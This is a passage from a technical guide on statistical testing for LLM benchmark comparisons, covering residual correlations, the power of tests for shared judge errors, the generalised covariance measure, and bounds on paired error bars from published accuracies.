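Test items usually look close to independent by this kind of standard. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports average Q3 values of 0.002 for GSM8K and 0.004 for HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. At most 1% of item pairs exceeded an adjusted value of 0.20. These figures describe pairs of items, so they give little information about whether two models make the same mistakes.

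*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) examined residual correlations between pairs of models. Many were strongly positive when its statistical model accounted for ability but treated all questions as equally hard. Adding a difficulty for each question shrank the correlations substantially, and some became slightly negative. Much of the apparent similarity was therefore a shared response to difficulty, though fitting the statistical model may itself have lowered the correlations.

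Q3 cannot identify the cause of the dependence it finds. A high value for two systems could come from shared training data or from a second kind of difficulty that a single number per item cannot represent. An error that every system makes is even harder to detect, because the statistical model treats it as item difficulty. For example, a question with a wrong answer key looks like a very hard question.

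### How many items a test needs

A test that finds no dependence is reassuring only if it would probably have detected any that existed. In *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, Sunkavalli (2026) calculated this probability, called the test's power, for panels of language-model judges. The test compares the judges with at least three sets of reference scores, such as human ratings. Each pair of reference sets gives an estimate of how much true quality varies between items, and large differences among the estimates suggest hidden dependence.

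Sunkavalli simulated judges who shared an extra error that did not affect the reference scores:

| Items | Chance of detecting the shared error |
|---|---|
| 500 | 6% |
| 2,000 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

The test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, so with 500 items, the size of SWE-bench Verified, it was practically useless for detecting this error. Its power also varies with the kind of dependence. The test was designed to detect a factor shared by the reference sets, and with 2,000 items it detected one of the same strength 99% of the time.

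A more targeted test did much better. It takes the average covariance between judges in the same model family and subtracts the average covariance between judges in different families, just as the repeated-run test compares sessions. In simulations with six judges in three families and 4,000 items, it detected a shared family error in all 100 data sets at every strength tried. It gave 4 false alarms in 100 data sets without such an error.

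An error that affects every family equally still cancels out. A badly worded prompt given to all the judges could cause such an error. Sunkavalli warns that no statistic calculated from the panel alone can separate this error from the error component that the judges share in the paper's model.

The simulated panels are also simpler than real ones. The model assumes that every pair of judges has the same covariance. A separate test rejected this assumption for both real panels that Sunkavalli examined, one of three human raters and one of six language models from different providers. The power figures are therefore a guide to how weak such tests can be, and evaluators should simulate their own panel before relying on them.

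### Why testing needs further assumptions

When the analyst conditions on a continuous measure of difficulty, even a very large number of items cannot make a test of conditional independence reliable without further assumptions. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that if a test's false positive rate is at most 5% for every conditionally independent distribution, its chance of detecting any particular kind of dependence is also at most 5%.

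The proof starts with data in which two scores are dependent given difficulty, and a test that usually detects this dependence. It then changes each difficulty value very slightly, so that the later decimal places record A's score. The data look almost the same, so the test will usually reject independence again. But A's score can now be read from the altered difficulty, so once that difficulty is known, A's score adds nothing to a prediction of B's. The scores are therefore conditionally independent given the altered difficulty, and the rejection is a false positive. The altered difficulty is as artificial as the hidden variable that Suppes and Zanotti constructed.

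Nobody expects real difficulty to work like this, and a test becomes possible once the analyst rules it out. Shah and Peters propose the generalised covariance measure, which assumes that a regression can predict each system's score from difficulty reasonably well. The analyst fits one regression for A and one for B, and multiplies their residuals on each item. If R_i is the product for item i, the test statistic is

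T = √n × mean(R_i) / standard deviation(R_i)

A test statistic beyond ±1.96 is evidence of dependence at the 5% level. The test is valid for large n if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n.

This condition matters more as the number of items grows. Suppose both regressions miss the true success rate by 0.05 on every item, in the same direction. This adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the average product. In the worked comparison, the average product has a standard error of about 0.014, so the effect is negligible. With 10,000 such items, the standard error is 0.0017, and the same misfit shifts T by about 1.5. Extra items increase the power of the test, but they also make it easier to mistake a poor difficulty model for shared errors.

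The measure also misses dependence that averages out to zero, as when chance moves two systems' scores in the same direction on easy items and in opposite directions on hard ones.

The impossibility result does not apply when the conditioning variable takes a few distinct values and there is plenty of data for each. An analyst can then test for independence within each value and combine the results. The repeated-run test relies on this exception, because it conditions on the exact item and collects several scores for it.

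### Bounds from published accuracies

Often a reader has only two accuracies and the number of items. This is not enough to calculate a paired error bar, but it does limit what the error bar could be. If q is the share of items that both systems get right, then

max(0, p_A + p_B − 1) ≤ q ≤ min(p_A, p_B)

where p_A and p_B are the accuracies. The variance of the difference on one item is

p_A + p_B − 2q − (p_A − p_B)²

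In the worked comparison, p_A is 0.70 and p_B is 0.60, so q lies between 0.30 and 0.60. The variance lies between 0.09 and 0.69, which leaves a wide range for z:

| Assumption about the scores | Both right | Standard error of the gap | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least possible overlap | 30% | 6.8 points | 1.5 |
| Uncorrelated | 42% | 5.5 points | 1.8 |
| Correlation of 0.33 | 49.5% | 4.5 points | 2.2 |
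| Greatest possible overlap | 60% | 2.4 points | 4.1 |

The same published accuracies are therefore compatible with either weak or very strong evidence for A. Publishing a standard error for each system does not narrow this range when each item gets a single right-or-wrong score, because the standard error can then be calculated from the accuracy and the number of items.

A reader can instead calculate how strongly the scores would have to be correlated for the gap to be significant. Here the correlation must exceed about 0.13. Most of the correlations reported earlier for current models were between 0.35 and 0.52, so A's lead is probably significant, though an unusual pair of models could be an exception.

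Publishing accuracies separately for easy and hard items raises the lower end of the range for z. A and B score 95% and 90% on the easy half, so they must both be right on at least 85% of it. On the hard half, they might never both be right. Overall, q is therefore at least 0.425, and z is at least 1.85 instead of 1.5. The upper end stays at 4.1 because A is more accurate than B on both halves.

Publishing one correlation alongside the accuracies nearly eliminates the uncertainty about z. If the correlation is 0.33, rounded to two decimal places, z must be between 2.22 and 2.24. Item-level results remove the remaining uncertainty about q. If the publisher identifies the questions, readers can also correct for clusters and faulty items. Wang urges leaderboards to release these results, ideally with several answers per question, so that outsiders can measure the noise themselves.

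All of these bounds concern chance. They do not cover a bias from a leaked answer or a judge who favours one system.

### Choosing a design

Some shared errors leave no trace in the scores, so the design of a comparison has to guard against them. Each of these remedies deals with one threat and leaves others in place:

| Threat | Remedy | What remains uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| One system gets easier items | Give both systems the same items and analyse the differences | Items that one system has memorized or can look up, and clusters that favour one system |
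| The prompt suits one system better | Use several prompts, with the same one for both systems on each item | Prompts unlike those in the sample, and answer formats that one system handles badly |
| The machine or server changes during the test | Interleave the runs in random order and repeat them on several days | Memory or time limits that suit one system, and delays on one provider's servers |
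| Luck in the answers hides a small gap | Use fresh seeds and average several runs per item | The choice of items, and mistakes that recur in every run |
| Luck hides a small gap between two versions of one model | Deliberately share a seed between the versions, with a new seed for each item | The choice of items, and most of the luck in long answers that soon diverge |
| The judge shares one system's mistakes or preferences | Use judges from separate families and check a sample against reliable labels | Mistakes common to all the judges, and errors in the labels |
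| Readers cannot calculate the paired error bar | Release item-level results with run, prompt and cluster labels | Any bias already present in the scores |
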